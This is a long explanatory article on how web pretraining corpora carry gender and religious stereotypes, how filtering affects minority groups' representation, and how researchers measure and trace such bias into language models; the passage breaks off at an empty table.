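# Bias from web pretraining data, and what filtering does to it for minority groups

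## What does it mean for web training data to be biased against a group?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn to write by processing an enormous amount of text, most of it from the public web. That text contains plenty of prejudice, including stereotypes about religion and gender, which a model can pick up. Before training, developers run the text through automatic filters meant to remove abuse, pornography and junk. Critics object that these filters also remove a lot of harmless writing by and about minority groups, so filtering meant to make models less offensive could leave them more biased. It is hard to judge this objection without defining "biased", because researchers use the word for at least three things, and a filter can improve one of them while making another worse.

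### How a model learns from text

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word, in a body of text called the pretraining corpus. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This is repeated over billions or trillions of tokens, and it works the same way whether the text is true or slanderous. If "she" usually follows "the nurse said that" in the corpus, a model that predicts "she" does better in training than one that doesn't.

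The standard measure of success is the loss, the average penalty per token:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln P(token | the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens in the text. A token to which the model gave a probability of one half adds a penalty of 0.69, and a token to which it gave one percent adds 4.6, so a lower loss is better. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters that reached a loss of 2.40 on held-out web text. A model would get the same loss if it guessed evenly among about 11 of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary each time, because e to the power 2.40 is about 11. Some papers report this number, called perplexity, instead of the loss.

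### Where the text comes from, and how developers clean it

Common Crawl, a small California nonprofit founded in 2007, regularly scrapes the web and gives the results away. It says its latest scrape, from November 2026, holds 2.2 billion pages. Some leading companies run their own crawlers, but almost everyone else who discloses their training data seems to rely on Common Crawl, according to Baack (2024), *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, which draws on interviews with the organisation's director and main engineer.

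Common Crawl's staff say it is not a copy of the internet, though people often describe it as one. The crawler favours sites that many other sites link to, directly or through a few steps, and takes more pages from them. Baack argues that this makes pages from digitally marginalised communities less likely to be included. Most of the archive is in English, and large sites such as Facebook block the crawler. Some groups are therefore underrepresented before any filtering. Common Crawl deliberately keeps hate speech in the archive because its director thinks some researchers need it and users should filter the data themselves.

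That sorting usually draws on some of the following steps.

1. Language identification uses a small classifier to guess the language of each page, so that the developer can keep only, say, the English ones.
2. Hand-written rules drop pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols to be ordinary prose.
3. A blocklist, which is a list of banned words, removes any document or sentence that contains one of them, as in C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus made from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot.
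4. A toxicity classifier scores text for rude, hateful or obscene content and removes whatever scores above a threshold.
5. A quality classifier scores text by its likeness to chosen reference text, such as Wikipedia, or by its rated usefulness, and keeps what scores high.
6. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies of the same text.

The order of the steps varies, and many developers skip one or two. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual sequence as quality filtering, then deduplication, then toxicity filtering. The pipeline in *AICC* (2025) removes exact duplicates first, then filters using lists of banned sites and keywords, and removes near-duplicates last. Still, *FLUX* (2026) describes the core design of Common Crawl pipelines as largely homogeneous.

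The steps remove most web documents. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training corpus for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The web portion of that corpus began as 252.6 billion documents. Rules and language identification cut that to 38.8 billion, and deduplication, which mostly discarded exact copies, left 9.7 billion. After the developers scored these for quality and chose a mixture of topics, 3.15 billion distinct web documents went into training, about one in eighty of the original documents. When a pipeline removes this much, even a modest difference in how it treats two groups' text can have a large effect on how much of each group's text remains.

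### Three meanings of bias

Suppose a developer deleted every document that mentions Muslims from a training corpus. The corpus would no longer contain stereotypes about Muslims, but a model trained on it would probably do badly on a news story about Ramadan. Whether this corpus is "less biased" than the original depends on which of these two effects is used to measure bias.

Stereotype bias is the tendency of a corpus or model to link a group with particular traits, roles or acts. Under-representation means text by or about a group makes up a smaller share of the corpus than some stated baseline. Worse performance means the model predicts or handles a group's text less well than other text. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025), a survey of 55 technical reports on language models, calls negative portrayals of a group representational harms and the group's under-representation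 an allocative harm.

Whether a group counts as under-represented depends on the baseline. One could compare its share of the corpus with its share of the population, of everything on the web, or of the raw scrape. Only the comparison with the raw scrape isolates the effect of the filters. A group can keep its share after filtering and still be badly under-represented if the crawler hardly visited its sites.

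### Measuring stereotypes

To measure bias in a corpus, researchers mostly count which words appear in the same sentence, paragraph or document as a group's name. For example, in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) took the paragraphs of C4 that contain "Jewish" or "Arab", counted the positive and negative words in them, and compared the share of positive words for each group. Association scores like these take little compute, even over billions of words, but they are crude because negative words can appear near a group's name without the writer being hostile to the group, as in a paragraph reporting an attack on a mosque that mentions "Muslim".

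A common way to measure bias in a model is to compare the probabilities it assigns to two nearly identical sentences. The best-known set of such pairs is *CrowS-Pairs* (Nangia, Vania and colleagues, 2020). Paid American crowdworkers wrote the pairs, and the two sentences in each differ only in the group they mention. In one pair, one sentence describes a discovery that nobody would expect from a female astrophysicist, and the other says the same of a male astrophysicist. The set has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, with 262 pairs on gender and 105 on religion. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and an unbiased model should score 50.

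A model may give a sentence about John a higher probability than the same sentence about Shaniqua merely because "John" is a more common word. Nangia and colleagues therefore leave the differing words out of the score. They hide each shared word in turn, record the log probability the model assigns to it given all the other words, and add up the results. This works for masked models, an older type that fills in a blank using the words on both sides. Nangia and colleagues knew of no tractable way to do the same for models that predict the next token, the type used in chatbots. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers still use the set on such models, scoring sentences by their log probability. If that score includes the differing words, it again depends partly on how common each name is.

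CrowS-Pairs has other weaknesses. It covers only stereotypes familiar in the United States, and its sentences lack context. Some of the less stereotyped versions sound odd, which lowers their probability for reasons unrelated to prejudice. The religion portion has only 105 pairs. A model choosing at random would usually score between about 40 and 60 on it, so a religion score of 56 is weak evidence of bias.

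*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (2018) introduced WinoBias, which tests for gender bias through pronouns. It uses 40 occupations and US labour statistics on how many women work in each. In a typical sentence, "The physician hired the secretary because he was overwhelmed with clients", the system must work out who "he" is. The answer is the physician, and it is the same if "she" replaces "he". A system that gets "he" right but "she" wrong has relied on the stereotype. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) defines the bias score as the system's performance on sentences that fit the stereotype minus its performance on those that go against it, so zero is ideal.

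### Counting what a filter removes

To tell whether a filter leaves a group under-represented, we need to compare the group's removal rate, the percentage of its documents that the filter deletes, with everyone else's. The group's rate can be misleading on its own. For example, the rules and language identification in *Olmo 3* removed 84.6% of all documents. If they had removed 38% of the documents mentioning some group, that group would have ended up with four times its original share of the data, even though losing 38% sounds severe.

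Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, puts that comparison in one number. Lexicographers have used it since 1990 to find words that keep each other's company, and Dodge and colleagues applied it to mentions of an identity and removal by a blocklist. Write g for "the document mentions the group" and r for "the filter removes the document". Then:

PMI(g, r) = log₂ [ P(g and r) / (P(g) × P(r)) ] = log₂ [ P(r given g) / P(r) ]

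The right-hand form is easier to read: it is the logarithm of the group's removal rate divided by the overall removal rate. Any base works, but in base 2, if the filter removes 10% of all documents and 20% of those mentioning the group, the PMI is 1. The PMI is zero if the two rates are equal and negative if the group's rate is lower.

Judging whether web data is biased against a group requires deciding which documents belong to that group, which could mean text about the group or text by its members. A page of abuse aimed at Muslims is about them but very likely not by them, while a Muslim woman's blog about bicycle repair is by a member of the group but may never mention religion. A blocklist containing words for sexual orientation would filter out text about gay people whoever wrote it, and a classifier that gives low scores to nonstandard grammar would filter out text by people who write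 that way, whatever the subject.

Researchers find text about a group by searching for identity words or, as Stranisci and Hardmeier did, for the names of people whose gender and origin they can look up. Text by a group is much harder to find because web pages rarely include reliable information about their authors. Dodge and colleagues considered it both infeasible and ethically questionable to guess who wrote a page, so they sorted documents by dialect instead, using a statistical model built from tweets and US census data. Dialect is an imperfect stand-in because many Black Americans write online in a style that such a model would not label African American English, the varieties of English associated with Black Americans. English has no comparable marker of a writer's religion, so text by religious minorities is almost unmeasured.

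### The loss gap

Measuring performance usually takes two trained models, one trained on the ordinary corpus and one on the filtered version. The researcher computes the loss of both on the same documents and subtracts to find how much the loss rises with filtering. The loss gap is the difference between the rise for one group's text and the rise for other text. Welbl and colleagues measured it for text about groups, using Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnicities, and for text by groups, using tweets in different dialects. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) makes much the same comparison with perplexity, for text that contains words such as "gay" or "Muslim" and for African American English.

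The subtraction is needed because some text is harder to predict even without filtering. Welbl and colleagues' standard model, before any toxicity filtering, had a loss of 5.53 on tweets in African American English and 4.77 on tweets in White-aligned English. A filtered model would still have that difference even if the filter had affected both dialects equally.

A small loss gap is only weak evidence that a group is unharmed, though a large gap is good evidence of harm. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter on a model's output lets through at least a fraction ε of any kind of text, it raises the loss by at most −(1/n) × ln ε per token, where n is the document's length in tokens. For example, if a filter blocks 99 out of 100 passages mentioning actresses, the loss on 100-token documents rises by at most 0.046 per token. That increase is easy to overlook, even though the model has almost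 stopped producing text about actresses. They warn that similar concerns apply to filtering the training data.

### Two filters compared

These measures can give conflicting results. In a made-up example, 100 of the 1,000 documents that mention a group are hostile to it. Filter A removes 80 of the hostile documents and 300 of the others. Filter B removes 10 of the hostile documents and the same 300 others.

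| | Before | After filter A | After filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile documents | 100 | 20 | 90 |
| Other documents | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| All mentions of the group | 1,000 | 620 | 690 |
| Hostile share | 10% | 3.2% | 13% |
| Fall in mentions | – | 38% | 31% |

Both filters remove about a third or more of the group's mentions. Filter A at least leaves text that is much less hostile, while the text left by Filter B portrays the group worse than before.

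The two filters have different effects because filter A removes 80% of the hostile documents and filter B removes 10%, while both remove 33% of the others. If a filter removes a fraction a of the hostile text about a group and a fraction b of the other text about it, the ratio of hostile to other text is multiplied by (1 − a)/(1 − b). So the hostile share falls only if the filter removes hostile text at a higher rate than other text (a > b), regardless of how much it removes in total.

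PMI cannot detect this. If each filter removes 10% of the whole corpus, the PMI between mentioning the group and removal is 1.9 for filter A and 1.6 for filter B, which makes A look worse. An audit that reports only removal rates cannot detect it either, and one that reports only the hostile share would miss the 300 harmless documents that each filter removed.

Filter B leaves 90 hostile documents instead of 100, but developers generally train on a fixed budget of tokens, about 6 trillion for *Olmo 3*. If they make up the shortfall with more text that has passed through the same filter, the number of hostile documents rises again, and 13% of the training documents about the group are still hostile.

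In a real corpus, somebody has to decide which documents are hostile, a difficulty the table doesn't show. Welbl and colleagues point out that judgements of toxicity depend on the raters and their cultural background. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, which is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it than when a white speaker does. Two careful raters could put the same page in different rows of the table, and if they differed on enough pages, they would disagree about whether a filter had made the group's portrayal better or worse.

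## Which religious and gender stereotypes are found in web text?

The text that language models train on links men with politics, war and crime, and women with marriage, sex and feelings. "Radical" appears near "Muslim", and insults appear near "Jew". Researchers found these patterns by counting words in the corpora, so the findings don't depend on how any model behaves. The evidence on gender is fairly consistent, but there is less evidence on religion, and some of it changes a lot with the choice of search term or scoring method.

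### Women and men

*The Pile* (Gao, Biderman and colleagues, 2021) describes an English corpus of the same name, which mixes Common Crawl pages with books, code, court opinions and scientific papers. To find gender associations, the researchers took the rate at which each word shares a sentence with "he", subtracted the rate for "she", and weighted the difference by the square root of the word's frequency. The adjectives and adverbs most associated with "he" include "military", "political", "guilty" and "criminal", while those for "she" include "married", "sexual", "soft", "emotional" and "worried".

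They also averaged the sentiment of the words around each pronoun, meaning how positive or negative those words are, and found no significant difference between men and women. The averages could easily be similar despite the stereotypes, because "happy" and "nice" are on the women's list and "guilty" is on the men's.

Women also appear less often than men. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the models of that name, gives counts for the English part of their pretraining corpus. Among documents containing "he", "she", "they" or a related form, 50.7% contain a form of "he" and 28.5% a form of "she". The word "female", however, appears in 50.0% of the documents that use any term for gender or sex, against 39.1% for "male". Meta's researchers suggest that this may reflect markedness, the habit of labelling only the less expected case, which leads people to write "female pilot" more readily than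 "male pilot".

According to *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024), 66.1% of the different words in the Pile appear together with "he" at least once, and only 43.9% with "she". Some of that gap may come from Spanish text in the dataset, since "he" is a form of the verb "to have" in Spanish.

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) provide the best counts on jobs in *How Far Can Bias Go?*. They searched Dolma, a three-trillion-token corpus, for 220 occupations, sampled 100,000 documents for each, and counted the gendered words in sentences that name the occupation. Only 28 of the 220 leaned female, with "homemaker" the highest at 84.8%.

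They then scored each sector of the economy by how far its occupations depart, on average, from an even split between male and female words. A score of 0 means an even split and 0.5 means all one gender. Construction scored 0.37, computing and mathematics 0.32, and healthcare support 0.01. Women hold most healthcare support jobs in the United States, so a nearly even split under-represents them.

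Adding more mentions of women would not necessarily remove gender stereotypes about occupations. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) audits about 2.1 million pairs of instructions and responses from the later training of Olmo 3, rather than web text. Female nouns and pronouns outnumber male ones by 7.7% in this data, yet most of the 15 occupations checked are still associated more with men.

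### Religions

Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of count for six religious labels. The words most associated with "Muslim" include "radical", those for "atheist" include "rational" and "skeptical", and those for "Jew" include "demonic", "stupid" and "criminal".

These lists contain a lot of noise. The first three words for "Buddhist" are "static", "final" and "private", which are keywords in the programming language Java, and the Pile contains a lot of code. The top word for "Christian" is "adrian", presumably because Christian is also a first name. Gao and colleagues point out that "religious" is high on the list for "atheist", which reflects what people discuss when they mention atheists, not what they think atheists are like. "Dating" is strongly tied to most of the religious labels counted in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), very likely because of dating sites.

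In the Pile, the words near "Buddhist" had the most positive average sentiment, followed by those near "Hindu", "Christian", "atheist", "Muslim" and, last, "Jew". Gao and colleagues suggest that "Jew" may score so low because people have long used it as an insult. If so, the low score partly reflects how that noun is used. The adjective "Jewish" does much better in C4, as described below.

*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) repeats the sentiment analysis on several corpora and gets a different result. Sentences containing most gender, racial and religious terms were neutral or weakly positive, whereas Gao and colleagues had found weakly negative sentiment for most terms. The later study scored whole sentences, while the earlier one scored only the words that most often appeared near each term. The sign of the result depends on that choice, so it is hard to put much weight on the average sentiment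 around a religion.

Almost all of this research covers English. One exception is Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, from the Indian company Krutrim, who tested Hindi web documents for stereotypes about Hindus and Muslims. They used the Word Embedding Association Test. It starts by turning each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, based on the company the word keeps in the corpus, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. A word's association score, s, is its average similarity to one set of attribute words (say, positive ones) minus its average similarity to an opposing set. Then:

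effect size = (mean s of Hindu words − mean s of Muslim words) / standard deviation of s over both sets

The score ranges from about −2 to 2, where zero means no difference. The web documents scored 1.43 for religion, which is very large. The team wrote the word lists by hand, with only 18 to 20 terms in each, so other lists might give a different score, but better lists are unlikely to make so large an effect disappear.

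### "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4

The most detailed comparison of two groups comes from Dodge and colleagues, who first tested a model for bias and then looked for the source of that bias. They gave UnifiedQA, a question-answering system based on T5 and pretrained on C4, 294,000 questions, each about two people of different ethnicities. In one, an Arab woman and a Jewish woman take classes together, and the model has to choose which of them was a bad driver, though nothing in the question supports either answer.

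An answer counted as positive for a group if the model chose that group for something good or chose the other group for something bad. An unbiased model's answers would be positive for each group half the time. UnifiedQA's answers were positive for "Jewish" 67.1% of the time, the highest of 15 ethnicities, and for "Arab" 37.0% of the time. Only "African" scored lower, at 36.6%.

Next they compared the words near "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. Their main word list came from the language of Reddit communities and had 250 positive and 250 negative words. They also counted separately for two of the corpus's larger news sources.

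| Text | Positive share near "Jewish" | Positive share near "Arab" | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | 73.2% | 65.7% | 7.5 |
| *New York Times* | 74.0% | 69.5% | 4.5 |
| Al Jazeera | 42.5% | 42.8% | −0.3 |

So the two groups rank in the same order in C4 as in the model. The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction. The gap shrank to 2.0 points with VADER, a general-purpose sentiment list, and to 1.4 with a short list based on the test questions. Dodge and colleagues think the Reddit list is the most robust of the three, but it gives by far the largest gap.

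Sentiment near the two labels is about equal in Al Jazeera, but both appear in far more negative text there than in the *New York Times*, probably because so much of Al Jazeera's coverage of Jews and Arabs is about war. A developer who trained only on Al Jazeera could report that the gap had closed, even though both groups would be worse off than in C4 as a whole. The sample is also small, with about 1,600 positive or negative words near "Jewish", so a real gap of two or three points could have gone unnoticed.

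"Arab" is an ethnic label, though people often cite this study as evidence of religious bias. Most Muslims are not Arabs, and millions of Arabs are Christians. "Jewish" can refer to a religion or an ethnicity, and Dodge and colleagues treat it as an ethnicity. They did not run the count for "Muslim".

They also say they have not shown that the text caused the model's bias. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because they compared only two of the 15 groups in the corpus. Two groups have only two possible orders, so the corpus would match the model half the time by chance. Counting all 15 would have been a much better test.

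### Hate speech

Stereotypes can be subtle, but some web text is openly hateful. Luccioni and Viviano (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, took a random 1% of the files in Common Crawl's scrape from late 2020, which gave them 5.8 million pages after filtering by language. They ran three hate speech detectors on the pages:

- HateSonar, a simple statistical classifier trained on web forums and Twitter, flagged 4.0%.
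- DELIMIT, a neural network trained on social media posts, flagged 5.2%.
- A list of hateful words and phrases flagged 6.4%, counting only pages with at least three matches.

The three methods flagged similar numbers of pages, but often different ones. The word list mostly caught racial slurs. HateSonar also caught debates about racial supremacy and conspiracy theories, and many of the pages DELIMIT flagged were pornography that mentioned violence against particular ethnic groups. The word list's total also depends on requiring three matches, since 17.8% of pages contained at least one. A single match could easily come from a news report or a page on the history of a slur.

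Meta's figure for *Llama 2* is far lower. Its classifier rated about 0.2% of English documents as more likely toxic than not, although Meta had chosen not to remove toxic text from the corpus. Part of the difference probably comes from the scoring. Meta scored each line separately and averaged the scores, so one vile comment under a long article would barely raise the document's score. Any estimate of how much of the web is hateful depends on how much hate a page must contain to count.

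Neither team broke its total down by target, so we can't tell how much of the hate was about religion. Luccioni and Viviano's examples include an antisemitic rant and an insult aimed at Arabs. For gender, the pornography may matter more than the hate speech. Luccioni and Viviano found three or more words typical of adult sites on 1.4% of pages, and they worry about how often such sites depict violence against women, especially women of colour. Such pages may partly explain why "sexual" is associated with "she" in the Pile.

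### Why the web is skewed

Dodge and colleagues located the servers for a random sample of 175,000 C4 pages and found that 51.3% were in the United States. For every 10,000 pages hosted in the United States, India hosts about 340, the Philippines 10, Pakistan 6 and Nigeria 3, although each of those countries has tens of millions of English speakers. These figures exaggerate the imbalance because many Indian and Nigerian sites rent servers abroad, but even if Pakistan's count were ten times higher, it would be less than 1% of the American total.

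This affects how the corpus portrays religion. Pakistan is overwhelmingly Muslim, about half of Nigerians are Muslim, and India has one of the world's largest Muslim populations. If these countries contribute so little text, non-Muslims probably wrote much of what C4 contains about Muslims. Luccioni and Viviano add that Common Crawl over-represents younger English speakers from rich countries, and that anonymity makes people in some online communities nastier than they would be in person.

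The *Llama 2* corpus is similarly skewed toward the West. About 8% of its documents use at least one of the religious terms that Meta counted, and of these, 33.2% contain "Christian", 15.4% "Catholic" and 13.0% "Jewish". "Muslim" is not among the five most common terms, so its share must be below 13%, although Muslims make up about a quarter of the world's population. Among documents that mention a nationality, 69.4% contain "American".

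Bias can also come from whom people choose to write about. Thaler and colleagues cite a finding that fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women. News sites are among the largest sources in C4, and news is mostly about unusual and often bad events. Gao and colleagues found negative average sentiment around all four racial groups they checked, including white people. They suspect phrases like "Asian man" often come from crime reports describing a suspect.

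### Stereotypes and accurate reports

Most construction workers are men, so a corpus that links construction with men is partly describing the world. Separating a stereotype from an accurate description requires comparing the corpus with outside facts. Thaler and colleagues compared Dolma with US labour statistics. The pattern across jobs was broadly realistic, with men dominating construction and women leaning towards care work, but women's share was lower in Dolma than in the actual workforce. Dolma therefore does not accurately reflect today's US workforce, though some of its text comes from other countries or earlier decades, when fewer women had paid jobs.

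Most stereotypes can't be checked against comparable data. For example, no official statistics show how often "radical" should appear near "Muslim", or "emotional" near "she".

A corpus can badly misrepresent a group even if every sentence in it is true, because how often people write about something can be very different from how often it happens. Suppose a group has a million members, ten of whom each commit a notorious crime, and each crime leads to 1,000 web pages that mention the group. For every hundred of the other members, there is one page that mentions the group in some other context. Half of the roughly 20,000 pages are then about crime, though only one member in 100,000 is a criminal.

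A count also gives "Muslims are radicals" and "it is a myth that Muslims are radicals" the same weight. Newer methods have the same problem. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares how strongly a group's name is associated with a stereotyped word and with its opposite, such as "lazy" and "diligent" for Italy. This helps to correct for how often people write about Italy, but a sentence mocking the stereotype still strengthens the measured association with it.

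A classifier that processes whole sentences could separate accusations from denials, though it would take more computing. It wouldn't show whether the remaining reports were a fair sample of the group's life. Even a statistically accurate association can be a stereotype when someone applies it to an individual. Most American surgeons are men, for example, but a reader who assumes that a particular surgeon is a man will be wrong about every woman in the profession.

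## How do stereotypes get from the text into the model?

Language models tend to assume that surgeons are men because learning to predict the next word leads them to copy the proportions in their training text. If the text usually calls surgeons "he" and nurses "she", the model will too. The evidence for this is fairly good for gender. When researchers changed the pronouns in part of a model's training text, its measured stereotypes weakened. But word counts don't explain all of a model's preferences, and there is very little comparable evidence on religion.

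### Matching frequencies

Suppose a corpus contains the words "the nurse said that" 100 times, followed by "she" 80 times and by "he" 20 times. A model gives "she" a probability of q and "he" a probability of 1 − q. Its average loss on those 100 pronouns is:

loss = −[0.8 × ln q + 0.2 × ln(1 − q)]

Suppose 80% of the pronouns for nurses in the training text are "she" and 20% are "he", and the model predicts "she" with probability q. Its average loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5, 0.50 at q = 0.8, and 0.93 at q = 0.99, where each "he" adds a large loss. The loss is lowest at exactly 0.8, the proportion in the text. (Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.8/q = 0.2/(1 − q), so q = 0.8.) Training therefore pushes the model toward the proportion in its corpus, whether the model starts out more or less stereotyped than the corpus and whatever the actual share of nurses who are women.

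A model can still write more stereotyped text than it was trained on, depending on how the developer turns probabilities into words. If the program draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities, about 80% of the nurses will be "she". If it always takes the likeliest word, all of them will be. Many systems do something in between, using a setting called temperature, T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of nurses who are "she" goes from 80% to 94%:

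0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.94

This is one route to bias amplification, the tendency of models to show more extreme social biases than their training data. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a family of open models for research on training, calls bias amplification one of the best established findings about bias in deep learning.

Most of the sentences a model has to continue are new, so it has to reuse what it learned from similar ones. It will probably favour "she" after "the exhausted nurse muttered that", even if that phrase never appeared in training. A model would be useless without this ability, but the ability also lets an association spread well beyond the sentences that contained it. Other words in a sentence can override the association, so a good model will favour "he" after "the nurse straightened his tie and said that".

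### When stereotypes appear

If models pick up stereotypes from word frequencies, the stereotypes should appear while a model is learning basic word patterns and be strongest where the corpus has the strongest associations. Yahia and colleagues tested both predictions on models whose developers publish the training data and the checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They mainly studied a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters from OLMo 2, an earlier family from the makers of Olmo 3. Including later experiments, they examined more than 780 checkpoints.

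They used a revised version of CrowS-Pairs, with 1,677 pairs, and StereoSet, which has 2,106 items and is scored the same way. Most StereoSet items keep the group the same and change the trait, as with the "lazy" and "diligent" Italians. They also tried BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions, but the smaller models tended to pick one answer letter regardless of the question.

The CrowS-Pairs scores of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model developed like this:

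| Point in training | All pairs | Gender | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.1% | 56.9% | 20.7% |
| 10,000 steps | 54.9% | 59.7% | 34.2% |
| 130,000 steps | 58.1% | 63.4% | 43.2% |
| End of pretraining (1.9 million steps) | 59.7% | 64.7% | 43.2% |
| After post-training | 59.7% | 65.6% | 44.1% |

The model's CrowS-Pairs score rose 13.6 points overall, with 12 of those points coming in the first 7% of pretraining. Most of the model's improvement on LAMBADA, which tests whether it can predict the last word of a passage, came in the same period. The two scores correlate at 0.90 across 40 checkpoints. This is weak evidence of a link by itself, since any two scores that rise quickly and then level off will correlate.

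An untrained model has no stereotypes, so it should score about 50, but the one in the top row of the table scores 21 on religion. The scoring method is probably the cause. Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log probability by its length in bytes, which is roughly its number of letters. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with fewer tokens for its length gets a higher log probability per byte. "Christian" is longer than "Muslim" or "Jew" but is usually still a single token, which tends to raise this value for sentences about Christians.

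That advantage should shrink as the model learns that some tokens are more likely than others. The religion score would then rise toward 50 even if the model learned nothing about Muslims or Jews, so its rise from 21 to 43 is very weak evidence of growing religious bias. The gender score is more convincing evidence of growing bias because it starts closer to 50 and ends further away. In the Pythia model, however, it barely rises, from 57.8% before training to 58.4% at the end.

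### Stereotypes and the corpus

The comparison with the corpus is more informative, because it asks which items a model answers in a stereotyped way. For each item, Yahia and colleagues took a sample of the model's own training text and counted how often the group's name appears within 40 words of the stereotyped term and of its opposite. They turned both counts into PMI, the measure of association described earlier, and subtracted one from the other. Apart from a small correction for zero counts, the difference simplifies to:

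Δ = log₂ [ ("lazy" near "Italy" / all "lazy") / ("diligent" near "Italy" / all "diligent") ]

So Δ is 1 if "lazy" is twice as likely as "diligent" to have "Italy" nearby. It is positive if the corpus favours the stereotype and negative if it favours the opposite.

They then ranked the items by Δ and by the model's preference, and correlated the two rankings while controlling for word frequency and sentence length. This should remove much of the distortion in the raw scores.

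There was no correlation before training. From step 2,000 onward, the correlation was positive and statistically significant for both models on both benchmarks. It rose sharply early in OLMo 2's training and then stayed fairly stable, even through post-training. It was also positive for most types of bias taken separately, so no single type produced the overall result.

This is much better evidence than two curves that rise together, and it covers far more cases than the comparison of "Jewish" and "Arab" in C4. It is still a correlation. A society that considers some group lazy will produce sentences with the group's name next to "lazy", but also jokes and stories that imply the same thing without the word. A model could learn the stereotype from those jokes and stories, in which case deleting the sentences that contain "lazy" would do little to remove it.

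Yahia and colleagues also studied how models store these associations. They added random noise to the model's internal representation of the word naming the group, which should obscure which group the sentence is about. Then they restored the original values at one point in the network and measured how much of the preference for the stereotyped sentence came back.

On gender items, the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model had an average preference of 0.241 in log probability per token, which the noise reduced by 0.096. Restoring the first-layer values for the group's word reversed 70% of that reduction. Values copied from the post-trained version of the model worked about as well, which suggests that post-training leaves the stored association largely intact.

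The noise left a preference of 0.145, or 60% of the original. Perhaps the noise didn't completely hide the group, or other words in the sentence revealed it. But some of the preference probably doesn't depend on the group, because the stereotyped word is more likely in that sentence whoever it describes. A StereoSet score well above 50 therefore doesn't measure only stereotypes.

### Chance and the choice of corpus

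If stereotypes come from the text, models trained on different text should differ more than models trained on the same text. Yahia and colleagues scored models of both kinds. Ten were Pythia models with 410 million parameters, trained on the same corpus but with different random starting values and document orders. The other 25 had about 1 billion parameters, and each was trained on a different corpus or mixture. The table gives the standard deviation of the scores in percentage points.

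| Score | Same corpus, 10 random seeds | 25 different corpora |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs, gender | 1.31 | 2.76 |
| StereoSet, gender | 1.36 | 1.65 |
| CrowS-Pairs, religion | 1.74 | 2.93 |
| StereoSet, religion | 2.74 | 2.70 |

On CrowS-Pairs, changing the corpus moves the scores about twice as much as chance does. On StereoSet, it makes little difference for gender and none for religion. The comparison is rough because the two sets of models differ in size, but it is a reason to be cautious about small differences between corpora. Among the ten models trained on identical text, the StereoSet religion score ranged from 60.8% to 69.6%, a difference of only seven of the test's 79 religion items.

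This is only weak evidence against the frequency account. Most of the 25 corpora are variants of a few large collections of English web text, so they presumably contain much the same stereotypes in much the same proportions, and models trained on them should be similar.

One suggestive result is that removing Reddit from a corpus called Dolma brought the gender score closer to 50 on both benchmarks. Other results look more like noise. Removing any of the sources tested, even computer code, raised the StereoSet religion score, though there is no obvious reason code would reduce religious bias. All of these models were compared with a single model trained on the full corpus, so if that model happened to score low, every removal would look harmful. Filtering for quality had no consistent effect. Keeping the top tenth of documents raised the overall CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points for one corpus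 and lowered it by 1.9 for another.

### Swapping the pronouns

The best way to find out whether the text causes the stereotype is to change only the text. Biderman and colleagues did this with Pythia, whose training they could replay exactly. For models of four sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, they repeated the last 21 billion tokens of training, or 7% of the run. They used the same documents in the same order but replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also repeated the last 63 billion tokens, or 21%, with the same change.

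Biderman and colleagues tested the models on WinoBias by asking which pronoun fits a given occupation. In every case, the retrained model chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original. The largest model went from favouring stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. The CrowS-Pairs gender score also fell at every size, most clearly in the larger models, and the models' general ability to predict text barely changed. The researchers leave open whether some of the variation in CrowS-Pairs scores comes from the models or from an unreliable test.

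So changing the last 7% of the text can shift a bias that formed much earlier. But the swap affected masculine pronouns everywhere, whether or not the document mentioned a job. A model trained on 21 billion tokens with almost no "he" may favour "she" for mechanics just because it favours "she" for everyone.

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted experiment on OLMo 2. They looked for WinoBias sentences in which the model identified the right person when the pronoun fitted the stereotype and the wrong one when it didn't. Then they searched a short stretch of the training data for documents that named the occupations in those sentences. In these documents, they changed "he" to "she" for stereotypically male jobs and, in a separate run, "she" to "he" for stereotypically female ones. They then retrained the model on the edited stretch.

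| Model | Jobs | Steps retrained | Test pairs | Documents changed | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
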